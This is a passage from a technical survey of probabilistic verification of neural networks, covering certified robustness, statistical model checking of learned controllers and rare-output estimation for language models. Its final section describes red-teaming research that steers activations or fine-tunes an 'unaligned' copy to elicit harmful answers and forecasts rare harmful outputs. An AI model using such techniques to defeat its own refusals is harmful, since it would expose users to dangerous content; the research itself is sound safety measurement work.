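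No larger radius is possible if p is the only thing known about f. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses information beyond p to look for larger radii.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the analyst draws noisy copies, counts the votes, and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to find a lower limit on p. If all n votes agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, this limit is 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ, the most that 100,000 samples can certify at this confidence level. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives a rounder figure of 4σ for the same number of samples, but certifying 4σ takes more than twice as many.

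| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Multilevel splitting is designed for rare events and might reduce these numbers. Cohen and colleagues considered Webb and colleagues' version but did not use it because it appeared to lack a formal confidence guarantee.

A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on about 57% of unaltered images. It was right and certified within a distance of 1 on 37%, and within a distance of 2 on 19%. Recolouring one pixel changes three colour values by at most 1 each, so it moves the image a distance of at most √3, or about 1.73. Therefore, for at least 19% of the images, no change to any single pixel can make the smoothed classifier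 wrong, provided the limits on p hold.

These certificates cover only g, so the car has to use g to benefit from them. The original network f may still misread a red light after a one-pixel change. Certifying one image with 100,000 votes takes ten seconds on a computer that evaluates 10,000 images a second. Classifying an image without certifying it takes fewer votes, but even 1,000 votes per frame at thirty frames a second would require three such computers. The votes taken while driving are also a random sample, so they occasionally give the wrong winner, and the usual procedure abstains when the result is too close.

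### Randomized ablation for few-pixel changes

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise. Their classifier keeps k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a "no information" value. The network classifies many such partial images, and the classifier returns the most common answer.

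If an attacker alters ρ pixels, most partial images don't show any of them, and those partial images are the same before and after the attack. Only a partial image with at least one altered pixel can change its vote. The probability of drawing one is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}},$$

so the attack can shift the vote share of any class by at most Δ. If the winning share is above 0.5 + Δ, the winner stays the same.

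In one example, an attacker alters five pixels of a 50,176-pixel photograph, and only 2,000 randomly chosen pixels are kept. Each altered pixel is hidden with probability about 0.96, and all five are hidden with probability 0.816. Δ is therefore 0.184, and a certified share above 0.684 is enough. At 99.9% confidence, 19 unanimous votes establish this, and the guarantee covers all of the roughly 3.5 × 10⁵⁷ ways to recolour five pixels. With 2,000 visible pixels, the guarantee can cover at most 17 altered pixels, because 18 would raise Δ above one half and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

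Keeping fewer pixels makes Δ smaller but the partial images harder to recognise. On digit images of 784 pixels, the voting classifier was about 32% accurate with 5 visible pixels and 97% with 45. With 45, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered changes to 16 pixels, compared with one for a competing method that used random noise. The certificates are probably conservative, since the median digit image withstood changes to as many as 31 pixels under actual attacks.

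A certificate for changes to sixteen pixels on full-size photographs is well beyond what few-pixel verifiers can prove, but those verifiers analyse an ordinary network without modifying it. Ablation needs a network trained on partial images, and the certificate again covers only the vote.

It also suits some images much better than others. Suppose the lamp of a distant traffic light covers 20 pixels. With 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels visible, 44% of the partial images don't show the lamp. If the rest of the scene gives no clue to the colour, the red share can reach 0.684 only if the network classifies many of those images as red. A network that outputs red when the lamp is hidden will do badly on green lights.

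### Proved bounds on the violation probability

An analyst who must keep the original network, and can't prove that it never fails, may still be able to prove that it rarely fails. *PROVEN* does this with the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. If a linear function is below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set, the margin can be negative only where the linear function is negative too. The probability that the linear function is negative is therefore an upper bound on the violation probability, and it is easy to calculate or bound for common kinds of noise.

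Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin of a digit image is at least 2.8 minus 0.1 times the sum of the changes to its 784 pixels, and each pixel may change by up to 0.05 either way. If every pixel increases by 0.05, the bound falls to −1.12, so the verifier cannot rule out a counterexample. But if the changes are independent and each have mean zero, they mostly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that the bound is negative with probability below 10⁻⁸⁶. This figure needs no confidence level because it isn't estimated from samples.

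The gains in practice are smaller than this example suggests. *PROVEN* reports an increase in certified perturbation size of up to about 75% on small networks at a tolerance of 0.01%, but of at most 32.8% on large ones. This is probably because a larger perturbation set makes the linear bounds looser. If they are too loose, *PROVEN* is inconclusive.

*BaB-prob* tightens the bounds with branch and bound, splitting on whether a ReLU neuron is on or off. In each branch, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the input belongs to the branch and has a positive margin. It sums the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over all branches, and stops when the total lower bound reaches the threshold or the total upper bound falls below it. Otherwise, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds.

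For the absolute-value network, one split is enough to find the probability exactly. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the output is below 0.5 with probability one half. The linear bounds for the whole range only place the output between 0 and 1, so they don't narrow this probability at all. After one split, the network is linear in each branch, and each branch contributes exactly one quarter to the probability. A larger network may need a huge number of splits, but the process must end because the number of neurons is finite.

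The table gives the share of problems that each tool settled within two minutes, for a threshold of 95%. PV splits the input space instead of the neurons. *BaB-prob* has two versions with different rules for choosing neurons, and the table uses the better one for each row.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 6 s |
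| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

Splitting the input space works better with five inputs, while splitting neurons works better with hundreds of inputs. But the noise in the digit tests was extremely weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it typically changed each pixel by about a sixth of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. Each digit and CIFAR-10 test also compared the correct class with only one randomly chosen wrong class.

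In theory *BaB-prob* gives a proof, but its experimental results were statistical. The tool proves its linear bounds, then uses 100,000 samples per branch to estimate the probability that a noisy input satisfies many linear conditions at once, because that probability is slow to calculate. More than 99.5% of the settled cases had a stated confidence above 99.99%. The true confidence may be somewhat lower, because the tool recalculates the confidence as it splits branches and stops once the value is high enough.

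*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with linear bounds and still proves its results. The method runs the network on sample inputs and uses the results to cut the input space into boxes, or hulls, that follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs. The verifier CROWN then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. A formula gives the probability of each box under Gaussian noise. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound. An unlucky set of samples leads to badly placed cuts and a longer run, but it can't make the bounds wrong.

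The method is limited in scale and precision. On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, it took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. The narrowest interval it proved for the probability of a safe output was 98.5% to 100%, and the widest spanned 7.6 percentage points. A rocket-landing controller with only 100 neurons but nine inputs was harder, with intervals between 8 and 65 points wide after 13 to 34 seconds. Part of that width comes from a looser stopping rule, which ignored boxes with a probability below 0.1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

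Plain sampling would estimate any of these probabilities to within one percentage point, at 99% confidence, with 26,492 runs. The resulting interval is narrower than the proved interval for eight of the nine ACAS Xu networks, and the runs take about three seconds at 10,000 a second. The hulls are worth computing if the engineer cannot accept a 1% chance that the interval is wrong, or wants to know which regions are proved safe.

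Boxes can also help to prove the property of pairs, that two similar real-world inputs nearly always receive similar scores. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues assume that a generative model produces the inputs from a few random numbers, and divide the space of those numbers into boxes. For each box, their algorithm PROLIP calculates a guaranteed limit on the network's slope over all the inputs that the box can produce. If the limit is low enough, the box's probability counts towards the proof. Mangal and colleagues implemented the analysis of a single box but only sketched the search that would combine the boxes into a complete proof.

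## Check a network that acts over many steps

An engineer cannot work out how often a car will run a red light from the violation probability for a single image. The car's network processes about thirty frames a second, and the harm from a wrong reading depends on what follows it. Misplacing an oncoming vehicle in one frame might do no harm. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of a perception system that does so repeatedly, which leads the car to misjudge the vehicle's speed and make a dangerous left turn.

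High accuracy can also hide a fatal error. In the game Frozen Lake, a player crosses ice with holes in it. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a hypothetical network that copies an expert everywhere except in one position, where it steps towards a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it plays badly. The paper recommends simulating whole games and comparing average rewards. SMC was designed for this setting, where each sample is a complete run and the property concerns what happens over time.

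### One misread frame or twenty

The figures in this example are illustrative. A car approaches a red light at 15 metres a second and needs 22.5 metres to stop. It should start braking 25 metres before the stop line, and once it starts, it keeps braking. If the network misreads the red light as green at that point, each misread frame delays braking by half a metre. The car stops two metres before the line after one misread frame, and 7.5 metres past the line after twenty. It crosses the line if the network misreads six or more frames in a row.

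Suppose the network misreads one frame in 1,000, and the car crosses the line if six in a row are misread. If the errors are independent, this has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. But consecutive frames look alike, so errors tend to come in bursts. Suppose the error rate per frame is still one in 1,000, but a misread frame is followed by another with probability 0.95. A burst then lasts twenty frames on average, and the car crosses the line with probability 0.001 × 0.95⁵, or about once in 1,300 approaches.

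In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) built such bursts into a driving simulator. Their error model switches at random between detecting an object and missing it, and they could set the share of time in each state separately from how long each state lasts on average. They argue that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error, which standard accuracy scores measure.

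### From a decision process to a chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system in which somebody makes choices and chance affects the results. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy π, which is separate from the MDP, specifies the action π(s) to take in each state.

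If the network is the policy, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big).$$

The network picks every action, which removes the choices without probabilities that ordinary SMC can't handle. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. To sample a run, the analyst runs the network to get an action, draws the next state, and repeats. Unlike an isolated classifier, the system has randomness of its own, but its failure rate is only as realistic as the probabilities in the model.

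### Deep statistical model checking on Racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced this combination of an MDP and a neural policy in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. They tested it on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car must drive across a grid without hitting a wall. The state is the car's position and velocity. Each of the nine actions changes the horizontal velocity by −1, 0 or 1 and the vertical velocity by −1, 0 or 1.

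Each action has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the velocity unchanged, which simulates a slippery road. For example, if a car at (5, 5) with velocity (1, 0) accelerates to the right, it lands on (7, 5) with probability 0.8 and on (6, 5) with probability 0.2.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for crashing. For a car starting at rest in each cell of the map, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability that it eventually crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. They estimated both to within 0.01 with 95% confidence and cut off any run at 10,000 steps. They needed few runs for cells where the car nearly always crashed or nearly always reached the goal, and the most for partly trained networks with mixed results.

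Colouring each cell by its crash probability shows where a network is unsafe. On the smallest of three maps, the probability was mostly below 10%. On the other two it exceeded 50% over large areas, and it generally rose with distance from the goal.

The researchers also raised the chance of a failed action to 50% and compared a network with the best possible policy, which an exhaustive model checker had computed. The network matched the best policy only near the goal line. Elsewhere, part of its failure rate was avoidable, even on such a slippery road.

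The maps also showed problems that were not visible in the training statistics. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training games on one track, the average return and the overall chance of reaching the goal both rose slightly, but in an area near the start, that chance fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started training from the starting line never learned to drive in the upper part, because its first successful route went through the lower part. Starting the training games at random positions produced much more robust networks.

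When the researchers refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs per cell hardly changed, although each run took longer. Covering every cell took a lot of computing time, about 158,000 processing hours for the scaling study.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the method treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the task. This requirement is harder to meet. Racetrack gives the network the car's exact position and speed, but for a network that reads camera images, the model would have to generate those images or realistically represent perception errors.

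### Controllers for physical systems

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Zarei, Wang and Pajic applied SMC to three simulated machines with neural controllers. They wrote requirements such as "the position exceeds 0.6 at some point in the first ten seconds" in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. The randomness came from the starting state or, for the magnet, the target position the controller had to follow.

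| System | Hidden layers of the controller | Requirement | Probability of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 25 neurons | Reach the top within 4 s | Below 30% |
| | | Within 7 s | 30–60% |
| | | Within 10 s | 60–90% |
| Two-legged robot | Two of 400 neurons | Walk 2.4 units in 5 s without falling, veering or tilting | 88–98% |
| | | Walk 3.0 units | 80–88% |
| Levitating magnet | Seven of 5 neurons | Accumulated error below 1.05 after 5 s | Below 50% |
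| | | Below 1.10 | 50–70% |

These ranges are partly an interpretation, because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about what "true" means, and the robot's table seems to list permitted failure rates as required success rates. The ranges follow the only reading in which more time makes success more likely and more distance makes it less likely.

Each decision took between two and about 330 runs on average. The robot's controller was too large for the verifiers available at the time. But these questions are coarse, and ruling out rare failures would take far more runs.

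The algorithm recalculates the significance level after each batch of runs and stops when it is low enough, a fault it shares with many common SMC tools. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in most earlier SMC methods for MDPs. Errors are most likely when the true probability is close to the threshold. Wald's test has an indifference region there, but Zarei and colleagues' method does not.

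In one magnet test at a 5% significance level, only 92 of 100 repetitions agreed with the majority. Chance could explain the shortfall from 95, and the majority could be wrong. A sound alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however often the analyst checks the results.

### When to compute the probability instead

If the states are few enough to list, sampling is unnecessary. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action in every state the policy can reach, and builds only that part of the model. The model checker Storm then computes the failure probability with only a small numerical error. *COOL-MC* (2026) applied this approach to learned policies for maintaining a network of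 bridges. Calculating the probability instead of sampling is especially useful for rare failures, which could take millions of simulated runs to observe.

A pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. MOSAIC, which Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed, groups them into boxes. It works in four steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs on a box, and split the box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece.
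2. Calculate a box that contains every state the action could lead to.
3. Repeat for the chosen number of time steps, and count any box that touches a failure state as a failure.
4. Compute the highest failure probability over all ways of moving between the pieces.

The result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every starting state in a box. Bacci and Parker tested a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, with controllers that had three layers of 64 neurons. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The difficulty is covering infinitely many starting states at once. From a single state, seven steps have at most 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes, which a computer can easily enumerate. For the pendulum, MOSAIC built about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after refinement, and took about 50 minutes. It proved that the failure probability is zero for part of the starting region.

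Seven steps is short compared with the training games, which could last 1,000 steps. The boxes also include states that the real system cannot reach, so a high bound does not show that the controller is unsafe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) has a similar source of error. It uses a verifier to list every action the network might take somewhere in a cell, then assumes that the network could take any of those actions at any point in the cell.

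SMC is the practical choice for a robot whose network has hundreds of neurons per layer, or for a run of 1,000 steps, because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. MOSAIC is better when there are few variables, the time horizon is short, and the engineer needs a guarantee for every starting state.

### The worst starting state

An average over random starting states can hide a dangerous one. If a car crashes from 2% of its starting positions and never from the others, its average crash probability is 2%, but its worst is 100%. The analyst may therefore want the maximum

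$$\max_{x_0 \in \Theta} P(\text{failure} \mid \text{start at } x_0),$$

where Θ is the set of possible starting states.

If the set of starting states is finite, the analyst can test each one, as in Racetrack, but must allow for the number of tests. With 500 cells and 95% confidence for each, an average of up to 25 estimates could miss by more than the stated error. To be 95% confident in all 500 at once, the analyst can allow each estimate a 0.0001 probability of missing by more than that. Under the Okamoto bound, this raises the number of runs per cell from 18,445 to 49,518. The result would still cover only cars that start at rest.

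Checking a continuous set requires an assumption about what happens between the tested points. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* (Musavi, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents HooVer, a tool that repeatedly divides the set into smaller regions and simulates runs from points inside them. Each region's optimistic score is its observed failure rate plus one allowance for random error and another for variation within the region. HooVer explores the region with the highest score next. In tests, it handled models with 18 state variables, eight of them uncertain at the start.

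The allowance for variation plays the same role as a Lipschitz constant. Musavi and colleagues can bound how far HooVer's answer is from the true worst case if the failure probability changes gradually near its maximum. But if a single unsafe initial state lies among safe ones, the assumed smoothness may be wrong and the search can miss that state.

### When the environment is not random

Even when the network's decisions are fixed, the model may still include choices made by others, such as other drivers or an attacker. In the red-light example, an attacker who could trigger one burst of twenty misread frames at any moment would do so at the braking point, and the car would cross the line every time instead of once in 1,300 approaches.

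A rule for making these remaining choices is called a scheduler, or strategy. Many SMC tools choose uniformly at random by default, which would make the attacker pick a random moment. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) samples the schedulers themselves. It gives each scheduler an integer. A hash function combines that integer with the system's history, or just its present state, to produce a scrambled but repeatable value that selects the action. One integer can therefore represent an entire scheduler, so its choices don't have to be stored.

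The analyst simulates many runs under each sampled scheduler and keeps the scheduler with the highest failure rate. Estimating the failure rates of 1,000 schedulers takes about 61,000 runs per scheduler for 99% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, compared with 26,492 runs for a single scheduler. Smart sampling reduces the total number of runs by dropping the half of the schedulers with the lowest failure rates after each round and giving their runs to the rest.

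That confidence applies only to the schedulers in the sample. Suppose the environment has two options in each of 30 states, and only one combination of choices is dangerous. There are about a billion combinations, so 10,000 sampled schedulers have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the dangerous one.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) states this limit for problems with several goals, such as saving time and avoiding hazards. Each sampled strategy is one the system can follow, so its results give a statistically sound bound from one side. If a sampled attacker makes the car fail at least 30% of the time, the worst failure probability is also at least 30%, with the same confidence. No finite sample gives a bound from the other side, because it may have missed a worse strategy. Sampling forever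 would eventually find every strategy in a finite model, but the analyst could not tell when that had happened.

In their experiments on a fruit-collecting task with about 2.7 billion states, sampling finished in 3 to 11 seconds, while the exact tool had not finished after an hour. On smaller versions of that task with two goals, where exact results were available, the sampled trade-offs were within 8% of the best by the paper's measure. But on one task with breakable bottles, they were off by a factor of 43 to 117.

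The factor was infinite in every configuration for nine of the thirteen Racetrack-based problems with a reference result. This can happen when the best possible penalty is zero and no sampled strategy achieves it.

An analyst who knows more about the model can get both a lower and an upper bound. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the analyst can try any available action during a simulation and knows which states could follow it, but not how likely each one is. Their method bounds the effect of each action, then combines these bounds across states to bound the best or worst probability over all strategies from both sides. With confidence sequences, it needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

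If the possible next states are also unknown, the analyst needs at least a lower limit on how small a nonzero probability can be. Otherwise no finite number of runs can bound the chance of an eventual failure. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has only ever landed tails. The probability that it eventually lands heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and any finite series of tails is compatible with both.

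## Apply the tests to language models

A language model also acts over many steps. It reads a prompt and adds one token at a time (a word or piece of a word), usually drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Unlike an image classifier, the model has a violation probability for each single input x,

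$$q(x) = P(\text{the answer breaks the property} \mid \text{prompt } x),$$

and the analyst needs no input distribution to define it. An input distribution is still necessary for the average of q(x) over many prompts. A user looking for trouble cares about the maximum.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Unlike colour values, letters can't shift slightly. A one-letter typo turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good" and reverses its meaning, while "I didn't enjoy this movie" shares no words with the original and means nearly the same. Counting changed letters or words therefore doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, and researchers haven't agreed on a distance that does. The analyst has to choose a perturbation set by hand, such as typing errors, synonyms or changes of layout.

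Some of these sets are small enough for a computer to enumerate. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 versions with one wrong letter, though it has about 3.1 million with two. Choosing the input distribution is harder. Records of real typing errors could supply a distribution for typos, but people's prompts change with the news, the product and what they have learned about the model.

### RoMA on two sentiment classifiers

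Levy and colleagues applied RoMA, which fits a normal curve to the confidence of the runner-up class, to two saved versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both versions were trained to label sentences as positive or negative. For each of 1,821 sentences, the synonym test made up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with others that had similar Word2Vec vectors. These vectors are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. The two versions scored 97.18% and 96.60%, and each run took less than 36 minutes.

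The confidence values were normally distributed for only 81.6% of the sentences on one version and 75.1% on the other. Some synonym swaps may also have reversed a sentence's meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. In those cases, the classifier should have changed its answer.

To test the effect of typos, Levy and colleagues replaced single characters with other letters, using 500 variants of each of 500 sentences. They also computed exact scores by trying every replacement in all 1,821 sentences. The values failed the normality test even after the Box-Cox transformation, but the estimated scores were still close to the exact ones. The estimate was 94.44% and the exact score 94.61% for one version, and 93.94% and 93.84% for the other. The typo runs took 10 to 11 hours.

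This agreement shows that a large sample can measure the rate of a common failure. At a true failure rate of 5.39%, 500 variants contain about 27 failures on average. The agreement is not evidence for the normal curve, because the data did not fit one. Like RoMA's agreement with Exact Count, it also doesn't show how accurate the method is for rare failures.

### Following the tree of possible answers

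When a model's answers are short, the analyst can calculate q(x) instead of estimating it by sampling. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token and has the probability the model gives that token. The full tree is far too large, so the method drops any token with a probability below 0.5% and any path with a total probability below 0.01%, and it stops after 20 tokens. The remaining tree is a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM computes its probabilities exactly.

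The method also adds up the probability it has dropped. Suppose the answers it keeps satisfy the property with probability 0.93 and break it with probability 0.02, and the dropped branches hold the other 0.05. In the worst case, every dropped answer breaks the property, so q(x) is between 0.02 and 0.07. In general,

$$P_{\text{kept}}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; q(x) \;\le\; P_{\text{kept}}(\text{violation}) + P_{\text{dropped}}.$$

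These limits hold with certainty, so they need no confidence level.

The main test used a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part and has a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Its developers had released versions trained on 1% to 70% of the data, and from 15% upward every plan on the test set was correct when the model always chose the most likely token. Under random sampling, the 15% version completed a plan within the kept tree with an average probability of 90.7%, and almost all of the remaining probability was in dropped branches. One property required shaping steps to come before finishing steps. For the 1% version, the method found a plan with a probability of 0.35% that starts with grinding, which is a finishing step.

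For the 70% version, the dropped branches held about 2.5% of the probability. Lowering the token threshold by a factor of 50 reduced this only to 1.9%, so the method could not rule out an ordering violation with a probability of 1%, let alone one in a million.

The gap is much wider for a model that writes molecules as strings of symbols, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The analysis took almost nine minutes per prompt on average. For the 90 of the 200 prompts with at least one chemically valid result, the total probability of complete strings in the kept tree averaged 24.8%, and that of valid ones 8.4%. The paper concludes that about two thirds of the probability on complete strings belongs to invalid molecules, but this applies only to the kept strings. Depending on what the dropped branches contain, the average probability of a valid molecule could be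 anywhere from 8.4% to about 84%. Longer answers widen the gap. If each step drops 1% of the remaining probability, less than 1% is left after 500 tokens.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating the probability of failures far too rare to measure with plain sampling or a pruned tree. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular token after a random text. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal strings, and ran each model on 4.3 billion texts to get reference values. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run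 the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to favour promising texts. One uses gradients to favour helpful tokens at each position separately. The other is a random walk that changes one token at a time and can find helpful combinations of tokens.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It has two versions. The better one splits each activation vector into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, turning 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent. The simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA fits one to confidence.

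Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate r of a true probability p as p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. This error is zero for a perfect estimate and penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The table gives the average errors over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
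| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The best result for four layers was an error of 1.48, which a single estimate would get if it were about four times too low or eleven times too high. Fitting a normal curve was barely better than making the same guess for every token. That comparison is a more relevant test of curve fitting for rare failures than the agreement near 94%.

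Even these results overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an analyst wouldn't know. They needed the adjustment because many estimates were zero, which makes the error infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the error measure with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no adjustment. They also added a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text.

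On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did as well as or better than recombination when the error measure penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, and worse when it penalized underestimates much more. Someone assessing safety might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. Splitting on activations also loses one advantage of ordinary splitting, because it produces failing activation vectors rather than prompts that someone can type in and check.

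Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that makes the model fail. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

### Rare answers to one prompt

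For a single prompt, we can test how often the model's random choices lead to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

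To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues shifted the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Another model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, estimates for harmful answers much rarer than that will mostly reflect its mistakes, even with a more efficient sampler.

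*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

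If the copy learns one route to the failure and almost never takes another, the method still underestimates the risk, even though the weights in the sample look stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights provide no guarantee about routes the sample missed. Splitting has the same weakness when failure regions are isolated.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk that doesn't require training a copy of the model. Each step cuts a generated story at some point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects it according to a score such as reading difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this walk found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. All three methods need access to the model's probabilities. Angell and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' methods also need its weights, so outsiders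 can't use those two on a closed model.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer can test perhaps a thousand prompts before release, while users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest q(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. Using extreme-value theory, as CLEVER does, they transformed the ten highest values in the sample and fitted a line to them. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

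The main test used four Claude models and automatically generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, it mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

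Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their direct estimates of harmful answers, and these were accurate on unseen prompts. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared on both sides of the split, which would make forecasting easier.

### When the user chooses the prompt

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Guarantees averaged over prompts do not hold for such users, because they can search for the rare prompts that fail. The typo scores have the same limit. A score of 94.61% means that about one typo in 19 makes the model fail, and a user who wants a wrong answer can choose that typo.

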